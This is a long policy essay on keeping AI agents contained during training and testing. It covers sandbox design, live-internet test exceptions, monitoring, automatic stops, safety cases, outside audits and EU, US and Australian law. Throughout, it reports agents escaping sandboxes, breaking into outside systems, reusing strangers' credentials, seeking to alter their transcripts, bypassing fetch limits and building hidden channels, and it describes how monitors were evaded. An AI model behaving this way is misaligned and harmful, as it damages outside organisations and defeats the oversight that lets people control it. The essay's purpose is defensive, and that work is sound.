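The network was only one of the two leaks, so it would be wrong to credit the whole drop in scores to closing it. A project's saved history can contain the repair even when the sandbox is offline. Cutting off the web can also remove legitimate help, such as a library's documentation. Unless testers put the documentation in the sandbox, some of the drop will come from the task being harder.

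A closed network also doesn't help when the grading is wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 coding tasks that had already passed a basic check. In 5,351 of them, or 30%, a plausible but wrong repair could still get full marks. In another 1,233, the tests required something that the bug report didn't mention, so the researchers added it to the report. An agent has no honest way to discover an unstated requirement and may look for the grading program instead, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Checking tasks this way should make scores more accurate and give agents less reason to leave the sandbox.

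Running tests offline makes it harder to compare results between companies. Anthropic points out that public tests of web search run on the live internet by default. If one developer moves such a test offline and another doesn't, their scores will differ partly because the networks do. A shared offline copy of the web would solve this, but somebody would have to maintain it and keep the test answers out of it. Until one exists, developers should state next to each score whether the test ran offline or on the live internet.

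### The dispute over realism

Sandboxes have traditionally been closed because security researchers use them to study malicious software. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that, after the summer's incidents, some specialists were nevertheless considering controlled internet access for AI tests. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argued that a test must get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure a model's abilities.

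There is a serious safety argument for letting a model download tools and look things up during a test. A criminal who uses the model to attack a company can do both. If the model can't do them in the test, it may fail at something it could do for the criminal, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

TNW points out that Irregular has an interest in this debate, because it sells such tests and because its own mistakes let models reach real organisations, but Lahav may still be right. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could organise themselves in the hundreds and use passwords that strangers had left in public. Few people designing a copy of a network would have thought to include either, so a closed test can understate what a model can do.

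A replica can include much of what the live internet adds to a hacking test. Testers can store tools and documentation in it, scatter passwords in unlikely places and let several agents work together. They can also hire people to defend the network, which matters because an undefended replica may make a model look more capable than it is. Results from a replica are also easier to repeat, since nobody outside the test can change the target halfway through.

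The remaining case is the behaviour of real organisations that don't know they are part of a test. Measuring a model against them might well be informative, but the developer and the public would benefit while the organisation under attack would be harmed. Security testing companies normally get a client's written permission before they attack its systems, even though a surprise attack would be more realistic. There is no good reason to let AI developers attack an organisation's systems without the same permission.

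Federico Charosky, the founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told TNW that "we can't put this genie back in the box", since models are already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intended it. That is a reason to look for past damage and prepare for more, but it doesn't justify more live testing. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said in the same article that there may be victims nobody knows about. If so, nobody can say how much harm live testing has already done or weigh it against the benefit.

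The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx raises a different difficulty, arguing that models must learn to behave on the live web at some point. OpenAI's recent models power agents such as Dots, which browse and use apps for customers. If such a model trains entirely offline, it first encounters real websites after the training that shaped its behaviour.

OpenAI, in effect, lets its own staff use the model first, with monitoring. This is safer than releasing it straight to customers, but the model still interacts with other people's systems. In one of Anthropic's October cases, a researcher at the company was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor a token. It used one to query the agency's database without paying.

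Before staff start using a model, developers could have it practise on live websites whose owners have volunteered. The owners would know what to expect, keep backups and report anything odd. They might want payment, and their sites would probably be better run than most. But the model would gain experience of real sites without being imposed on people who never agreed to take part.

### Five questions before granting an exception

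Some tests will still need the live internet. A developer can decide which ones by asking the questions below in order. The second to fifth matter only if the answer to the first is no.

1. Is a replica good enough for what the test is trying to measure?
2. Has the owner of each target agreed?
3. Can the access be read-only?
4. Who approves actions that could cause harm?
5. Who can stop the run, and how fast?

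The team that wants the exception should answer the first question in writing by naming the specific thing that a replica lacks. "Realism" is too vague for someone else to check, but an answer such as "the timetable changes while the agent is working" can be checked, and the team may find that it can simulate the change.

Consent should state which systems the agent may touch, what it may do to them and when. The person who gives it must have the authority to do so. A company can agree to an attack on its own web application, but it can't agree on behalf of the cloud provider that hosts the application or the other customers who share the same machines.

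Developers can't get written consent from every site a search agent might read. For ordinary public pages, they can reasonably rely on the owner's decision to publish, as search engines do, if the agent only reads, makes few requests and stops if a site refuses access. Publication is weaker than real consent, and it doesn't cover submitting forms, solving CAPTCHAs or using tokens to reach data directly. An owner who objects should be able to get the site removed from the test.

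Software has to enforce read-only access, because instructions aren't reliable enough. In another of the October cases, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

If a test requires risky actions, someone outside the team running it should approve them, ideally together with the target's owner. This limits the size of the test, because two people can review the important steps in ten runs but not in ten thousand. A test on the larger scale should not include risky actions.

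Each run needs a named person who can stop it and a time limit for doing so. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the concern arises. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

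The September escape went on for hours even though the alert met the target. Clubic reports that the alert arrived less than 12 minutes after the outside chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. Live tests should therefore stop automatically on a serious alert and wait for someone to restart them. A false alarm would then take up some of the developer's time, but if tests kept running until someone stopped them, a slow decision could harm other people.

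### A hacking test

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model could break into a medium-sized company's network. The team asks for open internet access so the model can download tools.

A replica is good enough here, so the team doesn't get its exception and the other questions don't need answering. The team can replicate the company's network with virtual machines and put a large collection of hacking tools and manuals on a server next to it. In a trial, the software records every outside request that the firewall blocks. If the model repeatedly requests a legitimate tool that isn't on the server, staff download it, check it and run the trial again.

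Now suppose the team wants to know whether the model can get past experienced defenders on a large working network, and has explained why hired defenders on a replica would not be a fair test. An insurance company offers its network. It signs an agreement that lists the machines the agent may attack and excludes its customers' data, its suppliers and its employees' personal accounts. The cloud provider that hosts some of the machines also consents to the test. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks traffic to everything else, so the agent cannot use a password for some other service.

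The access can't be read-only, because breaking in means changing things. The agent therefore pauses before it uses a password, installs a program or alters a file, and continues only if one person at the developer and one at the insurer approve. Either of them can cut the connection, which also closes automatically if the monitoring fails. Because every run needs so much human attention, the team might manage a dozen. It would do most of its testing on the replica and use these runs to check whether the replica's results were misleading.

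If the insurer withdraws the day before, the test doesn't go ahead. Running it on a similar company without telling them would be just as realistic, but it would be an attack on that company.

### A search test

Another team wants to test how well an agent answers questions about this week's news. A crawler can save the relevant pages an hour before the test, and the agent can then work offline. A copy from last month would be too old, but this one is recent enough, and every model that takes the test can use it.

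A live connection is harder to avoid if the test is about information that changes during the run. For example, an agent might have to follow train delays for an afternoon and warn a traveller who can no longer make a train connection. For most purposes, the team should replay a recorded afternoon. Suppose it has done that and now wants to know whether the result holds on the real service. The railway agrees to take part, and the team limits the agent to the railway's site.

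The agent has no command line or browser of its own. It passes an address to a fetching tool outside the sandbox, which requests the page and returns the text. The tool can't submit forms or pass on any tokens. It also has to check where each address finally leads, because the address the agent typed might redirect to a site outside the test. Anthropic found that several of its models, including Claude Opus 5, had used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit in its fetching tools.

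The test doesn't require any risky actions, so the tool refuses them all and nobody needs to approve them. If the agent keeps trying after a refusal, the run stops automatically, and a staff member on duty can stop it sooner. The tool also allows at most one request per second across all runs. Even if everyone missed the problem for half an hour, the railway would receive at most 1,800 requests for pages that are already public.

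## Checking that the limits hold

The fetching tool's limit protects the railway in the last example only if it works. The September escape and the incidents in Irregular's tests each involved a connection that nobody knew was open. Developers can catch such mistakes by testing the sandbox before a run, monitoring the agent during the run and examining the records afterwards.

### Before a run

The obvious way to test a sandbox is to run a small program inside it, with the same software and settings that the agent will have, and have the program attempt what the policy forbids. The program tries to open a website by name and by IP address, look up a domain name that is not on the allowed list, request a package that the package mirror does not hold, and contact another sandbox. If any attempt succeeds, the agent's run does not start. The test takes seconds, so it can run in every sandbox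 and catch a faulty software image even if only one sandbox has it.

A connection can fail because the outside website is down or the test program is broken, even if the sandbox isn't blocking it. The developer should run the same program on a machine that is known to be online, where the attempts should succeed. A name lookup can send a query out of the sandbox even if no answer comes back. To check for this, the developer can put its own name server on the internet, look up one of that server's names from inside the sandbox, and see whether the query arrives. This lookup test would probably have exposed the September fault.

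A connection test could also have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests. Meta has reported a similar incident linked to Irregular's testing, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Whoever starts a run should therefore test the connection, regardless of what the supplier has promised.

The domain names of invented targets need a separate check to confirm that nobody owns them. A domain can have an owner but no website, so the tester has to search the registration records instead of trying to open the site. The tester should do this shortly before the run, because anyone can register an unclaimed name.

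An unregistered name can be a problem too. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published did not exist on PyPI until the model created it, so a check for existing owners would have found nothing wrong. Testers should therefore use only package names, account names and email addresses that they already control or that nobody can register.

These tests find connections that are already open, but they miss services that an agent could break into and use as a route out, as OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for test attacks on every service a model could reach during training, including the stored copy of the web, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

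### During a run

Network equipment can record where an agent's traffic goes. The UK AI Security Institute's alert in July came from this kind of record. But if an agent uses a stranger's password on a permitted site, the traffic may look ordinary, so the developer also has to monitor the agent's commands and reasoning.

Before July, OpenAI monitored agents mainly in internal products and in frontier reinforcement learning. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were not running during the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which look for unauthorised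 access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents takes 20% extra computing, so 1,000 processors running agents need roughly another 200 to monitor them, though the amount varies a lot between kinds of work.

OpenAI had changed parts of this design by the end of October. An AI reviewer now monitors frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex directly, without the small detectors screening activity first, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

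OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of when its monitoring system surfaces a problem, which may be some time after the agent caused it. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even then, an agent that misbehaves just after one check could have an hour and a half: 30 minutes until the next check, 30 before the alert, and 30 while staff decide whether the alert is false. The September alert came much sooner. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic AI developer using methods from other safety-critical industries, and list the gap between 30-minute monitoring and the speed of agents among its weaknesses.

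For work that does go through the small detectors, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity they pass as harmless to the AI reviewer. If the detectors miss the same kind of misbehaviour n times, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The sample has a 5% chance of including a single case of misbehaviour and about a 64% chance of including at least one of 20. It is useful for finding repeated misbehaviour that the detectors can't recognise, but it will usually miss a single break-in. The reviewer also has to recognise the misbehaviour in the sample.

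Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it intends. If an automated grader penalised reasoning that revealed misbehaviour, training could teach the model to leave it out and still misbehave. OpenAI's guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not see the reasoning.

How much activity the monitors cover is just as important. In a review over the summer, METR estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work by somewhat weaker models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

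OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents broke into Hugging Face in the original incident. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, and its staff already knew what the attack looked like. Staff also may not act on an alert. In June, they received one and let the test continue.

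### Stopping automatically

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The most detailed account is 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The pause rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer acknowledged that alert promptly.

Training runs, like live tests, should therefore stop automatically after a serious alert. To limit the disruption from false alarms, the software could pause only the agent that caused the alert, and pause all other agents using the same service only if the service itself may be compromised.

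When the software stops an agent's program, it should also close the agent's connections, cancel its credentials and keep a copy of the sandbox for investigators. Anything the agent has set up elsewhere will still be there, so staff have to search the records for it. In July, for example, agents stored files in a stranger's account and ran code in another company's application, and shutting down OpenAI's sandboxes would not have removed either.

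Developers should rehearse all this. A harmless test program can imitate an escape by contacting a server that the developer owns, while staff time how long the connection takes to close. A rehearsal before September could have shown that an alert would not stop a run. The exercise should also settle who can order a wider pause. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws describe a power to pause or restrict agents without naming who holds it. Someone at each company may well hold that power, but outsiders can't tell.

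### After a run

The transcript of a run is useful evidence only if the agent cannot change it. In July, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to change their transcripts. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage, which accepts new records but does not let anyone edit old ones. Network records should go to a separate system so that investigators can compare what the agent wrote with what it sent over the network.

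No staff could read every transcript from a large training programme. AI models can review the transcripts first, and people can then read the cases they flag and a random sample of the rest. Searching for particular effects also helps, such as a submitted form, a new account or a password that the developer did not issue. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police, and a search for submitted forms could have found it the same day.

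OpenAI's guidelines also ask researchers to find out why serious misbehaviour happened. Researchers can repeat part of the training with a suspected cause removed, or restart an agent many times from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice. OpenAI would publish the conclusions and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents since July, Diario TI reports, citing Reuters. That figure does not show how many were harmed. A useful notice would give the times of the activity, the network addresses it came from, what the agent took or changed, and the name of someone who can answer questions. The recipient could then check its own records instead of relying on the developer's account.

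### OpenAI's attack on its own defences

In October, OpenAI published the results of a large red-teaming exercise in which its own models attacked copies of its research systems. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the agents worked in teams and used some of the company's strongest models, including the unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. OpenAI told them to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries, and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

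The exercise favoured the attackers. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and documents about possible weaknesses. In some tests, OpenAI started an agent outside its sandbox, beyond the monitors and in full control of the host machine, to see whether the outer barriers would still keep it offline.

The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. They combined flaws to escape from virtual machines, moved between internal systems, and reached the internet through internal services that still had limited outside connections. They also found hidden channels for passing messages between sandboxes that shared hardware or stored data. Most of these channels were slow, but even a slow channel can carry a password. OpenAI had pointed the agents to most of the channels or told them how to use one, so the results show little about whether agents would find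 them unaided.

OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the project behind Docker's containers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. These fixes also benefit the many other organisations that use this software. OpenAI also added a check for agents that try to coordinate secretly. Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer weaknesses as the exercise went on. This may be because the systems became safer or because those particular models had found all the weaknesses they could. OpenAI expects future models to find currently unknown flaws.

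OpenAI's main claim, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, is that the agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This could be true even if there were an easy route that the monitors would notice, or a hidden route that is hard to use. Since some agents did get online through internal services, the claim depends heavily on the monitors. TechCentral.ie reports that the monitors currently catch every attempt to bypass security, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's own.

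No outside assessor appears to have checked the claim. Diario TI describes OpenAI's post as the company's own account and notes that public records of the repairs support only part of it. METR and Redwood Research published a review of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, the day before the company made its claim, but they assessed the system as it stood on 21 July. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems that affected its safeguards in use, but neither group has verified this.

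### What a clean test proves

OpenAI reported the size of its exercise as hundreds of billions of tokens, but to judge how much a lack of escapes proves, an outsider would need to know how many separate attempts the agents made.

Suppose a developer makes 3,000 independent attempts to get out of a sandbox, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the probability that all 3,000 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

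(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true escape rate were above 0.1%, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time, so the developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. But the rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.1%, and at 0.1%, a million runs in which the agent tried as hard to escape would produce about 1,000 escapes.

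| Clean independent attempts | 95% upper bound on the escape rate | Escapes still possible in a million such runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | about 10 |

The earlier two-barrier calculation assumed that each barrier fails once in 100,000 runs. A developer would need the 300,000 clean attempts in the last row to support that figure for one barrier.

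The attempts also have to be independent. If the 3,000 attempts come from 30 groups of agents, and every agent in a group tries the same thing, they count as only 30 attempts, and the upper bound is almost 10%. The count restarts after a repair, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

Even a well-designed test may not match real training. OpenAI's attacking agents were told to escape and had inside knowledge of the systems, whereas most agents in training are only working on tasks such as finishing a spreadsheet or fixing a bug. The escape rate in ordinary runs could therefore be far below the upper bound from the test.

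Other differences make real runs more dangerous. A copy built for testing may not contain the mistakes in the real system, such as the wrong lookup setting in September. Real agents may have more time and interact with more agents than the test allows for, as the 1,200 on the July message board did. The model also changes as training continues, so a test of last month's version may not cover this month's. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track how often models detect tests and to block training when the figure passes a set threshold.

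### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines this evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim, such as "agents in this training programme will not harm outside systems", breaks the claim into parts and gives the evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments to justify deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, and argues that developers should be able to explain why they think development is safe enough.

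A simple safety case for an offline training programme might have these parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach outside systems | Connection tests before each run; clean red-teaming attempts | A changed setting, or a stronger model that finds new flaws |
| Monitors would notice an escape | Imitation escapes; replays of past incidents | Unmonitored activity, or agents that can hide |
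| The agent would stop before causing serious harm | Timed rehearsals | Staff who hesitate, or programs left running elsewhere |

The argument has to hold as a whole. In September, OpenAI's safety case failed at the third part as well as the first.

Writing the parts down also shows where they depend on each other. If the 3,000 clean attempts are consistent with up to 1,000 escapes in a million runs, and the monitors miss one escape in ten, about 100 escapes could go unnoticed. This assumes that agents able to escape are no better than others at hiding. If the same skills help with both, the number could be higher, so developers should test whether agents can escape and avoid the monitors in the same attempt. OpenAI tested for this combination in its October exercise.

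On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. This is a little weaker than requiring a safety case. OpenAI wants the documents to meet that standard eventually, but calls it an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. An aircraft maker can draw on long experience with similar aircraft, but an AI developer may be documenting a model with abilities no earlier model had.

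Under the guidelines, after the training team finishes its safety case, another employee would look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training. The company would also need to have a plan ready to pause all training that depends on the case if someone later discovers a flaw that could invalidate it.

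The dissenting report is a good idea because people who have spent weeks on an argument have trouble seeing its flaws. But its author and the leaders with vetoes work for the company, which loses money when training is delayed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines might not be enough but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented them.

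By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which now include red-teaming with large amounts of computing power. The company's safety advisers may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The guidelines would also give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case is valid.

### What outside assessors have inspected

Outside assessors have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models by sending them prompts over a remote connection, which reveals little about sandboxes or monitoring. In an embedded assessment, the assessors work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff.

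The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave substantial access to systems and information, and that the exercise uncovered several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report. METR sent Anthropic a 26-page report and gave some of its own staff a redacted version.

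METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the review from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could inspect internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their company-issued computers never left the building. Besides the way to hide actions from the monitors, they found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a way for Codex agents to get around restrictions and act with all the user's permissions.

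OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier for a pilot study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted, an assurance that readers of the later summary do not have.

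Both embedded reviews focused on monitoring. To check whether a sandbox is closed, assessors would also need to run their own connection tests, see the results of the developer's red-teaming and watch a rehearsal of an automatic stop. They could start with the developer's list of risks and ask which test covers each one. Carlucci and colleagues found no public record of who writes the policy that a sandbox enforces. Assessors inside the company could ask that person how the policy has changed.

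Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, because a developer's systems can change the week after a visit. They recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive material, but not merely embarrassing findings. Assessors would disclose whether any redaction affected their conclusions. If a serious problem remained unresolved, they could take it to the company's board or another oversight body.

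Developers worry that assessors could carry trade secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they work for a rival. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already admit outside inspectors, so confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse inspection altogether. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors, but so far the companies have been able to decide what the assessors see and how much of it they may publish.

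## What the law requires now and what has been proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI let those assessors in voluntarily. Legislators wrote most existing rules on advanced AI for released products, but the incidents of 2026 happened mainly during training and testing. How much a law would help depends on whether it covers training and internal tests, requires isolation, and requires developers to report incidents, and on who enforces it.

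### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale). The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks (including those that stem from developing the model), report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

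But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrow this exemption by counting a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe should therefore manage the risks of training it. The rules less clearly cover a model that never goes on sale. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that Article 55 did not apply to that model.

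Article 55 doesn't mention sandboxes. Its security duty covers protecting the model from intruders, not preventing the model from reaching outside systems. A firewall that stops a thief from copying a model out also blocks some of an agent's traffic, but a developer could guard its models very well against theft and still give agents in training open access to the web.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. The safety chapter covers a model's whole life and requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control and cyberattacks. Its security measures include running models in sandboxes, such as virtual machines, to guard against a model copying itself to outside systems or sabotaging its developer. Signatories may use different measures that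 achieve the same aim. They also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, which a signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, but a few crafted queries to a government statistics site probably would not. Reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the Code doesn't oblige the company to tell the owner of the affected website.

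The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power on 2 August 2026, after the July attack.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

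SB 53 extends to work inside the company, although it does not specify whether a training run counts as internal use. It doesn't require isolation, so it obliges a developer to train agents offline only if the developer's framework promises this. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of that promise. The developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

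The reporting duty has a high threshold. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition covers only incidents involving death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests such harm. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that looked for ways to alter their transcripts in July come closest to that description, but a developer's lawyers could still argue that breaking into a few companies' servers falls well short of the required risk.

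New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Its penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can sue them.

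A shorter deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June, and it told the government in mid-September. A 72-hour deadline would have passed well before then. But New York's rule would not have applied, because the incident caused no injuries and little damage. The rule also covers reports to New York, not to Australia.

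Illinois has enacted SB 315, which adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. An auditor could check what a developer's own records cannot prove to an outsider, such as whether a sandbox was closed during a run. How much the audits achieve depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that carefully follows a weak framework will pass.

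### The White House accord and the proposals in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court or regulator can penalise a company for ignoring the accord, but it could still influence how companies behave, especially if an auditor finds a problem and the board has to respond.

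The federal government has pressured developers without a statute. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes two cases. In June, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Both interventions concerned release, so they did not constrain agents already running inside a developer's systems, such as the OpenAI agents that took over the company's package service that same month.

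Proposed federal legislation includes the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, a package from Senator Mark Warner, a Senate draft with a duty of care, and a draft bill from Anthropic. None binds developers unless Congress enacts it.

A power to shut down a model and a duty of care would affect training in different ways. A shutdown power works after something has gone wrong, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone uses the power. A duty of care, as courts usually understand the term, requires reasonable precautions whether or not a company has promised them. Those could include isolation, especially now that OpenAI has said its frontier models can train without live internet access. A developer that left the connection open would have to explain why a precaution its competitor uses was unreasonable. But courts often settle such questions years after the harm, so a duty of care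 gives engineers less guidance than a written rule about network access.

### Australia's planned rules

Australia has gone furthest in responding to an incident of this kind. Its government ordered a review after the Medicare incident, in which an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to a statistics portal. The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026 and has accepted all of them, but it has not released the findings behind them.

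Several recommendations are weaker than the headlines suggested. Under Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Accepting it commits the government only to considering a reporting duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) also notes that the review creates no reporting rule and sets no start date.

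Recommendation 4 asks the government to explore protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses. A near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed. In May, for example, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in the package service to get online, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Companies have little reason to volunteer such information if a regulator can use it to fine them.

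Other recommendations are about the government's own agencies. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-written summary of news reports, lists clearer rules on when agencies must report incidents and a push to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet. According to the summary, the Medicare agency took four days in September to investigate the breach and report it to the country's cyber-intelligence service. Better-protected portals would help against both human and AI intruders, and the government can work on them without waiting for new legislation.

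The firmer commitment came in a separate announcement on the same day. The government said it would legislate safety and security duties for every "frontier AI" company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six. The companies would have to

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use;
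- look for serious risks in their models and manage them;
- let independent evaluators examine the models;
- tell the government rapidly about incidents;
- publish a safety and security framework and maintain it; and
- adapt when new technology leads to new standards.

The first duty would clearly cover training. It might also cover sandboxes, depending on what "security controls" means. If the eventual law follows Article 55 of the EU's Act, the phrase could mean protecting models from theft. Adding one clause that requires controls on which systems a model can reach, as well as on who has access to the model, would remove the doubt.

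A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the institute would carry out the independent assessments. The society asked who the assessors would be and how anyone would know they could do the work. The concern is fair because checking a sandbox takes different skills from testing what a model can do.

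There is no draft bill yet. The government expects to publish more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the legislation in 2027. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement doesn't define "frontier AI company", "serious risk", "notifiable incident" or "rapidly". If the definition of a frontier company depends on the computing power used to train a model, it could leave out a small developer whose browsing agent submits forms on government websites.

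### The parliamentary committee

An Australian parliamentary committee that had been examining AI since August wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, recommending that independent experts be placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

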